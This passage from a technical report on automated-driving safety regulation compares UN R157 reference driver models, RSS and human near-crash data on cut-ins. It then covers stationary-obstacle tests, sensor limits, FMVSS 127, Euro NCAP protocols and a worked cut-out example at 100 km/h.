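R157 also uses 5 m/s² as the threshold above which braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The difficult band can be narrow. In the example, it covers starting gaps from about 28 to 31 m, so misplacing the other car by a few metres would change the class of the test.

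For model 2 the bands depend on the two measures, and a collision is unavoidable if the simulated driver crashes.

| Scenario | Easy | Medium | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | PFS up to 0.85 | PFS above 0.85, CFS below 0.9 | CFS 0.9 or more |
| Cut-out or braking lead vehicle | PFS 0 | PFS above 0, CFS below 0.5 | CFS 0.5 or more |

Mattas and colleagues explain that cut-outs need their own thresholds because, when the obstacle is stationary, the two measures are very similar and the CFS becomes large in almost every run before the brakes take effect. They therefore grade a cut-out by the measures' values at the moment the driver notices the danger.

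Authorities must include both difficult and unavoidable critical scenarios in their tests. Where a collision is unavoidable, the manufacturer has to show, by testing or on paper, that the system does not unreasonably change its control strategy, for example by switching itself off. The example cut-in from 25 m is unavoidable under model 1 but only difficult under model 2, so a system that hit the other car could meet the standard under model 1 and fail it under model 2.

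### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A third approach comes from the car industry. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye developed, is a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a crash, even if it cannot avoid every crash that others cause. Its central formula gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle:

safe gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − V²/(2B)

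Here ρ is the reaction time, a is the ego vehicle's highest acceleration, b is the braking it can reliably achieve and B is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the ego vehicle accelerates at a for the whole reaction time and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at B from the start. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. The ego vehicle has to respond only when both distances are too short.

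Mattas and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.75 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for both vehicles. For two cars at 120 km/h, this gives a safe gap of 38.8 m, or a headway of 1.2 s. If the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap would be 61.9 m. The formula's safety margin depends on the values chosen for it, and the same is true of models 1 and 2.

### Four models on the same cut-ins

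Mattas and colleagues compared model 1 with the explicit cut-in limit in R157, the Fuzzy Safety Model and a simulated driver who follows the RSS rules. They took the 99 most severe cut-ins, those in which TTC fell to 5 s or less, from highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways near Cologne. No one crashed in any of these cut-ins, so a model that crashed when put in the human driver's place wrongly classified the collision as unpreventable.

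The fuzzy and RSS models avoided all 99 collisions. Model 1 failed in 9 cases and the cut-in limit in 14, although the human drivers in those cases never braked harder than 3 m/s². The drivers avoided collisions by slowing down early, which neither model 1 nor the cut-in limit allows for.

A model could also get a perfect score on this test by braking for everything. To check for that, the researchers used 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes where neither left its lane. The fuzzy model braked in 15,782 of them, or 6.5%. The RSS driver braked in only 786, but much harder, because it cannot brake gently.

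*Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) reports a larger set of artificial cut-ins, simulated at the German Aerospace Center. The researchers adapted the JRC's published code and varied the speeds, the gap and the sideways speed. The last two columns of the table give the share of these simulations that ended in a collision.

| Model | Collisions in 99 real cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs | Simulated collisions, up to 60 km/h | Simulated collisions, 70–130 km/h |
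|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 3 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| R157 cut-in limit | 14 | 0 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| RSS | 0 | 786 | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The percentages say nothing about how often such crashes would happen on a road, since a reckless cut-in counts for as much as a mild one. The mix of cut-ins also affects the ranking. Model 1 did better than the cut-in limit on the real cases and clearly worse on the artificial ones. What both studies agree on is the large difference between models that anticipate and models that wait. (For cut-outs, where nobody can see the obstacle in advance, Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation made no difference.)

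The RSS driver collides when a car close ahead drifts very slowly into its lane, because it brakes and stays alongside the car. An ego vehicle that kept its speed would be past before their paths met. The fuzzy model's check on crossing paths prevents this collision.

One reason to be careful with these results is that the JRC was testing its own model, which later went into R157 partly because of this comparison. Another is that the tested version used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking, while R157 uses 4 m/s². In the example cut-in, the lower value makes the PFS start to rise at 134 m instead of 101 m. The tested driver was therefore more cautious than the one in R157, which should brake less often when it doesn't need to.

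Model 1 may also have been at a disadvantage. Mattas and colleagues describe its driver as having judged the risk once the other car has moved 0.72 m beyond the wandering zone, whereas R157 allows a fixed 0.4 s for this. The two rules give the same time at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s, but at 0.5 m/s the car takes 1.44 s to move 0.72 m, over a second longer than R157 allows. If the shared code follows that description, both studies made model 1 react too slowly in gentle lane changes, where anticipation seemed to help most.

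### Comparison with drivers in near-crashes

Models 1 and 2 are meant for judging emergencies, so Olleja and colleagues tested them on near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. They started with 685 critical events involving a cut-in or a merging vehicle, reviewed 209 and kept 38. They left out events in which the driver steered instead of braking, because the models can't steer. They also left out events that distraction contributed to, because a careful driver is presumably not distracted.

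For each event, they reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and radar. They then removed the driver's response, so the ego vehicle continued at constant speed from the moment the driver had started to brake, and gave control to one model at a time. With no response from either the driver or a model, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
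| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Events with no response | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

Model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. All three of its crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly, which fits the fixed delays described above. Model 2 braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, by more than 2 s in five of them. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The researchers concluded that model 1 "seems to be neither competent nor careful" and that model 2 may be too careful.

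The case against model 1 is stronger, because it crashed where real people did not. However, the sample is small. Model 1 crashed in three of the 24 events where a response was necessary, or 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 32%. The drivers were also not an elite group. Two thirds were under 35, compared with a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and young drivers tend to notice hazards later. Near-crashes are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash, so relying on them could have made the humans look better than they are. This effect is probably small, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes.

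The case against model 2 is about timing, and Mattas and colleagues had already offered a response. In their view, a reference driver only has to sort collisions correctly into preventable and unpreventable. It need not brake at the same moment as human drivers, and a manufacturer remains free to make its system drive differently. If that is right, braking 0.7 s early does no harm by itself.

Olleja and colleagues describe how a reference driver model could class a collision as preventable when a competent human might have had no chance of avoiding it. A car drifts slightly towards the ego vehicle's lane, then swerves into it a second or two later. Model 2 avoids the crash because it has been braking since the drift, which a competent human would have ignored as ordinary. The automated system would then be held to a standard that no person could meet. This seems plausible, but the 38 events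 can't show how often it happens, because the human drivers avoided a crash in all of them. Testing it would require data from real crashes that attentive drivers failed to avoid.

Both models lack what the researchers call urgency, the tendency of people to respond faster when a situation is more critical. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different experiment, where participants reacted markedly faster in the more critical of two scenarios. A model in which surprise builds up as a collision becomes more likely reproduced this pattern, with median reaction times generally within 0.2 s of the human ones. About a tenth of the participants in the more critical scenario crashed without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted.

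Waymo, the robotaxi company, has built a reference driver called NIEON on a similar idea. The name stands for a non-impaired road user with "eyes on the conflict". According to Olleja and colleagues, NIEON models a driver who expects others to act in certain ways and starts to respond when events contradict those expectations, so the reaction time varies. They suggest considering the approach for future benchmarks.

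### How much the choice of model matters

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often reference models disagree. They trained a simulated road user to cause collisions with an automated vehicle, then used three reference models to assess whether a careful driver would have avoided each one. In scenes based on city traffic, 88.7% of the collisions were avoidable under the fuzzy model, 79.7% under a Japanese careful-driver model of the same kind as model 1, and 97.1% under RSS. All three models classified 73.8% as avoidable and 2.2% as unavoidable. For the remaining 24%, whether the automated vehicle had failed depended on the model used.

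The fuzzy model's figure was lower on recordings of Chinese highways, at 76.4%. None of these percentages describes ordinary traffic, because the researchers designed the simulated attacker to produce avoidable collisions. The 24% is still a problem for anyone who wants a single pass mark. The models rank in the same order as in the German simulations, with RSS the strictest and the careful driver the most lenient.

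### Is a human the right standard?

A human standard gives manufacturers a definite target and doesn't depend on the system under test, and most people would accept that an automated car should at least match a good driver. Mattas and colleagues compare this standard with other ways to regulate. An authority could limit total crashes or deaths, which is what the public cares about, but a manufacturer would find it very hard to prove compliance before sale. The authority could instead prescribe how the system must drive, which is easy to check but may rule out better solutions. A list of collisions to avoid is a compromise, and they admit that avoiding those collisions gives little indication of how many crashes a system will prevent overall.

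Machines and people also have different strengths. The R157 cut-in limit allows an automated system 0.35 s from noticing the danger to full braking at 6 m/s². If a system with that delay noticed the cut-in in the example at the moment model 1 finished judging the risk, it would avoid the collision from a starting gap of about 23 m, whereas model 1 needs 28 m. Alms and colleagues remark that in some of R157's example cases even a simple real system could outperform the requirement, but could not tell whether the drafters intended this.

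The annex to R157 states that a system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. The general requirements go further and oblige a system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. Read literally, this makes the human driver a minimum. But the general requirement, unlike the driver models, supplies no numbers, so in practice it is probably much easier to fail a system for doing worse than the simulated driver than for doing no better.

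The simulation also gives its driver the other vehicle's exact position and speed at all times, which is an unrealistic advantage. The comparison therefore leaves out perception, as do the scenario descriptions discussed earlier, and neither model specifies how far away a careful person would have recognised an obstacle such as an overturned truck.

The choice of human reference driver is not settled. R157 defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, compares them with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Read literally, that means an average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points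 out that the comparison could rest on almost any measure of driving, including crash statistics, traffic violations or effects on traffic flow.

Regulators still use human drivers as the standard. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), listed as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A system must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), and manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The safety case still needs to specify which collisions a competent driver can prevent, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) treats that as a question for further research.

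## A stationary vehicle or object in the lane

A stationary blocker is a vehicle, person or object at rest that fully or partly blocks the ego vehicle's lane, such as a broken-down car, a fallen pallet or someone standing next to a crashed vehicle. Because the blocker is not moving, the ego vehicle does not have to predict its behaviour. The United Nations text requires the system to stop in time, even if the reference driver could not have avoided the collision. Whether the system can stop in time depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and how early the system recognises the blocker.

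### The blocked-lane tests

The approval authority chooses the exact speeds and positions for R157's track tests, but the tests must include at least these blockers:

- a stationary car
- a stationary motorcycle
- a standing pedestrian
- a target that represents a fully blocked lane
- a target that is only partly in the lane
- several obstacles in a row, for example a motorcycle and then a car
- a blocker on a curve

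(The same list includes a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h, for ego speeds up to 60 km/h.) The system passes if it avoids a collision at speeds up to its specified maximum, the highest speed the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions. Manufacturers may use simulation elsewhere in the approval process, but not in place of these track tests.

The car is probably the easiest of these targets to detect. A motorcycle is less than half as wide and reflects less radar energy, and a pedestrian reflects even less. In the row of obstacles, the car's strong radar echo can hide the weaker echo of the motorcycle in front of it. A system that detected only the car and planned to stop 2 m behind it would hit the motorcycle, which is about 2 m long.

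When a target is only partly in the lane, the system has to detect it and locate its edge. If a car on the hard shoulder extends 0.5 m into a 3.5 m wide lane, an ego vehicle 1.9 m wide can still pass within the lane with 1.1 m to spare. If the car extends 1.9 m, only 1.6 m is left, and the ego vehicle has to stop or use the next lane. R157 does not specify how far the target must extend into the lane, so authorities can make this test much easier or harder.

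On a curve, it is hard to tell which lane an object is in. At a distance d on a curve of radius R, the lane lies about d²/2R to the side of the automated vehicle's current heading. For a radius of 1,000 m and a distance of 150 m, this offset is 11.3 m, or about three lanes. A stopped car that appears to be directly ahead may therefore be off the road, while one that appears to be far to the side may be in the ego lane. If the system estimates the radius at 1,200 m, it misjudges the lane's position at that distance by 1.9 m, more than half a lane.

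For the car target, R157 accepts either a mass-produced vehicle or a soft dummy that looks like one to the system's sensors. Authorities may also use targets that represent vehicles with poor radar signatures, such as very small ones or those with plastic or carbon-fibre bodywork, but these targets are optional, so a system can be approved without being tested on them.

### Objects that the car may drive over

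R157 has a separate test for the opposite error, braking hard unnecessarily. It uses a "passable object", which a car can drive over without unreasonable risk to anyone, whether or not a tyre touches it. The regulation's examples are a manhole lid and a small branch. The system must not start an emergency manoeuvre with braking harder than 5 m/s² because of such an object. Authorities run the test with no vehicle ahead, behind a car and behind a motorcycle. A lead vehicle can hide the object, leaving the system less time to identify it.

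To pass both tests, a system has to distinguish a blocked lane from a manhole lid. It could pass the blocked-lane test alone by braking hard for everything stationary, or the manhole-lid test alone by ignoring everything stationary. Both tests also have to use the same software and settings, since a manufacturer could otherwise make the system more sensitive for one and less sensitive for the other.

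Needless braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. If two cars travelling at the same speed brake equally hard to a stop, the second driver needs a headway at least as long as their reaction time to avoid a collision. At 130 km/h, a driver who follows 0.8 s behind and takes 1.2 s to react has a gap of 29 m but needs 43 m.

The limit of 5 m/s² is fairly generous. A system that braked at 4.9 m/s² for every manhole lid would pass, although this would be uncomfortable for passengers and could endanger following traffic. R157 also defines a passable object by the risk of driving over it and gives no maximum height. Many objects that fall off trucks, such as planks, ladders and strips of tyre, are somewhere between a small branch and a blocked lane, and the two tests provide little guidance on how a system should treat them.

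### Speed and detection range

The manufacturer must declare the system's forward detection range, which is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. R157 sets a minimum range for each maximum speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². In the table, the first two columns come from the regulation and the others are calculated with the braking-distance formula.

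| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 18.2 m | 1.09 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 37.8 m | 12.2 m | 0.63 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 10.6 m | 0.48 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 62.5 m | 12.5 m | 0.50 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 12.8 m | 0.46 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93.4 m | 16.6 m | 0.54 s |
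| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111.1 m | 18.9 m | 0.57 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 19.6 m | 0.54 s |

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), braking at 5 m/s² takes 36.1² / (2 × 5), or about 130 m. The minimum range of 150 m therefore leaves just under 20 m, or about half a second, before the car must brake. At 100 km/h, it leaves 12.8 m and slightly less time. At 60 km/h, where the minimum range is 46 m, the system has more than a second. The 46 m figure presumably dates from the original regulation, which allowed no speed above 60 km/h.

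Half a second would be too short for the simulated drivers in R157, who need 0.75 s before they start to brake. At 130 km/h, they would need 157.5 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s². An automated system has an advantage because the detection range, as defined, already includes the time the system needs to recognise the object. Much of the half second is needed for brake force to build up. At the rate R157 assumes for its simulated drivers, the brakes take 0.4 s to reach 5 m/s², which adds about 7 m to the stopping distance. This leaves about 12.5 m, or 0.35 s, for everything else.

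The system can also brake harder than 5 m/s² if it detects the obstacle late. At 6 m/s², the time left at 130 km/h is 1.1 s. But R157 treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it, so the table in effect requires a system to detect a blocked lane from far enough away to stop without an emergency manoeuvre.

That reserve is limited. If a system at 130 km/h recognises a stopped car from 100 m instead of 150 m and needs the same 0.54 s before it brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the car at 80 km/h. At 7.6 m/s², the hardest braking of the simulated driver in model 1, it still hits the car at 33 km/h.

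Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the required sensor range doubles between 90 and 130 km/h. A system whose sensors reach only 75 m in rain can therefore be safe if it slows to 90 km/h and its brakes can still deliver 5 m/s².

A car may not be able to stop in time on a slippery road. With the friction coefficient of 0.4 used earlier, it needs 167 m to stop from 130 km/h, not counting any delay before braking. To stop within 150 m, including a delay of half a second, it would have to drive no faster than about 116 km/h. R157 requires the system to reduce its maximum speed in such conditions, according to its actual detection range and braking capability. The system therefore has to estimate how slippery the road is before it needs to brake hard, which is difficult on a patch of ice.

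A separate track test checks the declared range. The car approaches a motorcycle and a pedestrian, placed in its own lane and at the outer edges of the adjacent lanes, and testers verify that it detects them from at least the declared range, so a figure that holds only for large trucks isn't enough. The system must also monitor its own performance while in use. For example, R157 suggests checking that the sensors have detected at least one object at or beyond that range since the vehicle started.

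### Why sensors miss stationary objects

A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. For an ego vehicle at 130 km/h, a truck ahead driving at 80 km/h has a closing speed of 50 km/h, which distinguishes it clearly from the stationary surroundings. A stopped car has a closing speed of 130 km/h, the same as a bridge, a road sign, a crash barrier or a drinks can on the road, so closing speed alone does not distinguish it from them.

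Designers of early adaptive cruise control systems commonly discarded echoes from objects that the radar had never tracked in motion, so that the car would not brake for bridges and other fixed objects. This was reasonable for a system that followed moving traffic while a driver watched for everything else, but it also discarded echoes from stopped cars. As a result, the same system may stop smoothly behind a car that it has followed to a halt, then fail to react to a car that was already stationary when it came into range, which drivers find confusing.

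The filter is there because harmless stationary objects are far more common than blocked lanes. Suppose a car drives 15,000 km a year on motorways and passes one bridge or overhead sign per kilometre. If its system mistakes one in a thousand of them for an obstacle, it will brake unnecessarily 15 times a year, while the driver may not meet a single car stopped in a traffic lane.

When two objects have the same speed, the radar has to separate them by distance and angle, and it measures angle coarsely. At a distance of 150 m, a radar with an angular resolution of 2° can separate two objects side by side only if they are at least 5.2 m apart, which is more than the width of a lane. A stopped car and the barrier beside it may therefore merge into one echo. Some radars don't measure height. A sign 5 m above the road is less than 2° above a car's radar at 150 m, so even a radar that measures height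 needs a fine resolution to tell the sign from a car below it. Newer radars with more antennas can separate such objects better, which makes it less necessary to discard stationary echoes.

A camera has much finer resolution, but the system has to identify objects from the image. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 50° field of view, a car 1.9 m wide is about 26 pixels wide at 150 m, and a pedestrian about 7. A plank 10 cm high, seen from 130 m, is less than two pixels high. Determining whether a distant car is moving is also difficult. When the ego vehicle approaches at 130 km/h, the image of a stopped car 150 m away widens from 26 to 30 pixels in half a second, while that of a car driving at 80 km/h widens by only about one pixel. The system therefore has to distinguish the two by a difference of less than three pixels.

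**Unusual shapes** are a problem for cameras because most recognition software learns from example images, which show many cars from behind but very few overturned trucks, jackknifed trailers or mattresses. Software that identifies only familiar categories may treat an overturned truck as part of the background, even when the image is sharp. Some systems therefore also look for free road surface and treat anything that interrupts it as an obstacle, but they can then mistake shadows, patches of new asphalt and manhole lids for obstacles.

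**Partial overlap** requires accurate measurement of the obstacle's lateral position. At 150 m, a car on the hard shoulder just clear of the lane and one extending 0.5 m into it differ in direction by about 0.2°. A system that brakes for both will often brake needlessly, but waiting until it is sure leaves it less distance to stop.

**Night and glare** make obstacles harder for cameras to detect. Dipped headlamps usually light up a person in dark clothing only at distances well short of 150 m. A parked car has reflectors at the back, but an overturned truck may show only its dark underside. A low sun can saturate part of the image, and a pale trailer may be hard to distinguish from a bright sky.

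Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can detect an object in the dark and without recognizing its shape. It can miss small objects at long range because few pulses hit them. Pulses 0.1° apart, for example, are 26 cm apart at 150 m, so only about two fall across the width of a pedestrian. Lidar also works less well in fog and spray, which scatter the light.

Most systems combine several sensors, but this only partly resolves the conflict between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose a radar and a camera each independently miss one stopped car in 100. If the automated vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect something, it misses almost 2 stopped cars in 100. If it brakes when either does, it misses 1 in 10,000, but nearly every false alarm from either sensor makes it brake. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because a small, dark or partly hidden object is hard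 for both sensors to detect.

R157 states in general terms that a single perception error, with no faulty component, should not lead to a hazardous event. It leaves manufacturers to show how their design achieves this. In practice this favours designs with more than one kind of sensor, although the regulation doesn't require any particular kind.

### The US standard for emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not braked or is braking too lightly. It is driver assistance, not an ADS. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets requirements for it in cars and other light vehicles up to 4,536 kg. The text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains two tests with a stationary car. In one, the test vehicle approaches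 at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h and must avoid contact without help from the driver. In the other, it approaches at 70 to 100 km/h and the driver brakes about one second after the collision warning.

The driver's braking in that second test is deliberately too weak for an emergency. Without help from the system, it would slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). From 100 km/h, the car would travel 28 m in the second before the driver brakes and another 98 m before stopping. If the warning comes less than 4.5 s before impact, the system has to add its own braking.

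In a third test, the car drives at 10 to 55 km/h towards a stationary adult pedestrian dummy facing away from it. The dummy is lined up with a point a quarter of the way across the car's front from the right. Testers run the test in daylight and in near-complete darkness, once with dipped and once with full headlamps.

| | R157 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | ADS | Automatic emergency braking |
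| Stationary car | Up to the system's maximum speed, at most 130 km/h | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Standing pedestrian | Up to the system's maximum speed | 10–55 km/h |
| Stationary motorcycle, fully blocked lane, row of obstacles | Yes | No |
| Position of the target | Varies, including partly in the lane | Car centred, pedestrian a quarter of the way across |
| Curve | Yes | No |
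| Light | Chosen by the authority | Car in daylight, pedestrian in daylight and darkness |
| Limit on needless braking | 5 m/s² | Less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) more than the driver's own braking |

Emergency braking differs from a planned stop by an ADS in more than speed, because it can start later. On the dry, high-grip surface that the standard requires, a car can brake at perhaps 9 m/s² and stop from 80 km/h in 27 m. The system can therefore delay its decision until the stopped car is about 30 m away and 130 pixels wide in the camera image described above. An ADS stopping from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² has to decide when the stopped car is only about 30 pixels wide.

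FMVSS 127 is stricter about needless braking, which it tests in two ways, both at 80 km/h. In the first test, the car approaches a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, which gives a radar echo but is safe to drive over. In the second, the car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 m apart, which leaves 1.3 m on each side of a car 1.9 m wide. A system that brakes for every stationary echo would fail both. As in R157, these tests are paired with stopped-car tests.

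The test conditions exclude many of the sensing problems described above. The road is straight and dry, with no rain or fog, no bridge or sign overhead, and nothing within 7.4 m of the car's path except the test objects. Testers don't drive towards a low sun. These rules make results repeatable, but a pass shows little about how a system would respond to a stopped car under a bridge at sunset. The standard also has no truck or motorcycle target, despite their large share of the fatal crashes in Kidd's study.

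Manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It gives no failure rates, but the result suggests that stopping for a stationary target is not yet routine for production cars, even at speeds well below 130 km/h.

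### Euro NCAP and driver assistance

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also tests emergency braking. Its ratings inform buyers but do not affect whether a manufacturer may sell the car. The July version of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes tests in which the car approaches a stationary car or a stationary motorcycle from behind. The targets are standardised dummies. All the pedestrians in the protocol's frontal scenarios walk or run, so it has no direct equivalent of the standing pedestrian in R157 and FMVSS 127.

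The protocol describes overlap by the point on the front of the test car that would hit the target's reference point, with 0% at the kerb-side edge, 50% in the middle and 100% at the opposite edge. The target car can also stand at an angle, in which case the test car may hit one of the target's corners first.

Each scenario has up to three levels of difficulty. The standard range covers the basic, most controlled version. The extended range changes only the speeds and the point of impact. The robustness layers add complications meant to reward systems that also work outside the laboratory. For example, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds a parked dark SUV just beyond the path of a crossing pedestrian. Of the tests discussed here, these layers come closest to the clutter of a real road. They are limited as evidence for an ADS because they assess a system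 that steps in late, with a driver present.

A second protocol, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), assesses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance while the driver supervises. It gives credit only for what the cruise control achieves with braking of up to 5 m/s², plus a 10% tolerance, so a car can't earn these points through a last-moment emergency stop. Of the 15 points for adaptive cruise control, 6 are for its response to cars, 5 for motorcycles and 2 for pedestrians and cyclists. A car that passes at a given speed must have recognised the target early enough to brake moderately, so these tests are closer to R157's detection table than the emergency braking tests are.

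The same protocol awards a few points to cars that exchange warnings about local hazards, including stopped vehicles and items on the road, through a cloud service or direct radio link. Such a warning can reach a car long before its own sensors detect the obstacle. The car still needs those sensors when it is the first to reach a new obstacle or when no connected vehicle has reported it.

The legal difference between assistance and automation is who has to notice the stopped car. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It uses the same definition of detection range as R157 and the same 5 m/s² threshold for an imminent collision. It also states that such a system may not recognise everything around it, and that the driver therefore remains responsible at all times. If the system misses an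 overturned truck, the driver is supposed to brake, whereas the driver of a vehicle approved under R157 may legitimately be looking elsewhere.

A good result in FMVSS 127 or Euro NCAP tests is therefore useful evidence about sensors and brakes that an ADS may share, but it can't replace the blocked-lane tests in R157. NHTSA has not yet set equivalent tests for automated systems. In a planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess the safety of these systems. It expects to eventually identify driving skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests.

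## A stationary vehicle revealed when the vehicle ahead changes lane

A cut-out is most dangerous when a stationary obstacle is ahead of the lead vehicle. For example, the lead driver may swerve around a broken-down car, leaving the ego vehicle heading straight for it.

In a cut-out, the lead vehicle hides the stationary vehicle ahead until changing lane. A system that can recognise a stopped car from 150 m on an open road may therefore first detect one in a cut-out at 80 m. A longer-range sensor doesn't help if the lead vehicle blocks its view. The time available to respond depends mainly on how late the lead vehicle changes lane and how closely the ego vehicle follows it.

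### The parameters

On a straight road, these values describe a simple cut-out:

- the speeds of the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle
- the headway
- the distance from the front of the lead vehicle to the blocker when the lead vehicle starts to move aside
- the lead vehicle's sideways speed
- the widths of the lead vehicle and the blocker
- the length of the lead vehicle

The parameter list in R157 includes all of these, along with the sideways offsets between the vehicles and conditions such as road friction and lighting. It omits the lead vehicle's height, although this determines whether a sensor on the ego vehicle's roof can see over that vehicle.

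The values depend on each other because the lead vehicle has to miss the blocker. If both are 1.9 m wide and centred in the lane, the lead vehicle must move 1.9 m sideways before its front reaches the blocker. At a steady sideways speed of 1 m/s this takes 1.9 s, so a lead vehicle travelling at 100 km/h must start to swerve at least 53 m before the blocker. The worst case is a late, fast swerve, because a slower one has to start earlier and gives the ego vehicle more room.

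### What R157 requires

The United Nations text has an explicit formula for cut-ins but none for cut-outs. It requires the system to detect the risk of collision when an obstacle appears suddenly and act to minimise it, and allows for cases where this does not prevent a crash. The reference drivers therefore matter more here than for a blocked lane in plain view.

Neither reference driver can start to react until the lead vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. Model 1 starts to brake 1.15 s after that, and model 2 after 0.75 s. Model 2 skips its check for crossing paths because the blocker is already in the ego lane. It calculates its two safety measures for the blocker instead of the lead vehicle.

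The 2.0 s headway assumed for model 1 is the longest at which a cut-out counts as dangerous, but the system does not have to keep it. Up to 60 km/h, a car's minimum headway under R157 is 1.6 s or less, and above that speed national rules on following distance apply. An automated system may therefore follow more closely than the driver it is compared with.

In the R157 track test, the system must avoid hitting a stationary obstacle that becomes visible after the vehicle ahead swerves around it. The test must be run with the car, motorcycle, pedestrian, fully blocked lane and row of obstacles from the blocked-lane tests. Single targets stand in the middle of the lane. R157 does not require this test with a partly blocked lane or on a curve.

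The public-road test must also include a cut-out, for example when the vehicle ahead takes an exit. The lane ahead will usually be clear, so this mostly tests whether the system closes the gap smoothly.

### A worked example at 100 km/h

The ego vehicle and the lead vehicle both drive at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a headway of 2.0 s. The lead vehicle is 4.5 m long, and a stopped car is somewhere ahead of it. Model 1 is driving the ego vehicle. From the moment the lead vehicle has moved 0.375 m sideways, the driver needs this distance to stop:

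1. In the 1.15 s before braking starts, the ego vehicle travels 31.9 m.
2. While the braking builds up over 0.6 s, it travels another 16.2 m and slows to 25.5 m/s.
3. At the full 7.6 m/s², it needs 42.8 m more.

The total is 91.0 m, of which the headway provides 55.6 m and the length of the lead vehicle 4.5 m. The other 30.9 m must be between the lead vehicle and the blocker when the lead vehicle begins to clear the lane. If it begins any later, the simulated driver crashes and the collision counts as unpreventable.

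At this limit, the lead vehicle is 1.1 s from the blocker and still has to move 1.525 m sideways to miss it, which takes a sideways speed of about 1.4 m/s. If it moves sideways more slowly than that and still misses the blocker, it must have started early enough for the ego vehicle to stop. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and a shorter headway. Its last column gives the sideways speed at which the lead vehicle just misses the blocker.

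| Speed | Headway | Distance needed to stop | Headway distance plus lead vehicle | Minimum gap from lead vehicle to blocker | Sideways speed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 2.0 s | 42.3 m | 37.8 m | 4.5 m | 5.6 m/s |
| 100 km/h | 2.0 s | 91.0 m | 60.1 m | 30.9 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 130 km/h | 2.0 s | 138.1 m | 76.7 m | 61.4 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 100 km/h | 1.0 s | 91.0 m | 32.3 m | 58.7 m | 0.7 m/s |
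| 130 km/h | 1.0 s | 138.1 m | 40.6 m | 97.5 m | 0.6 m/s |

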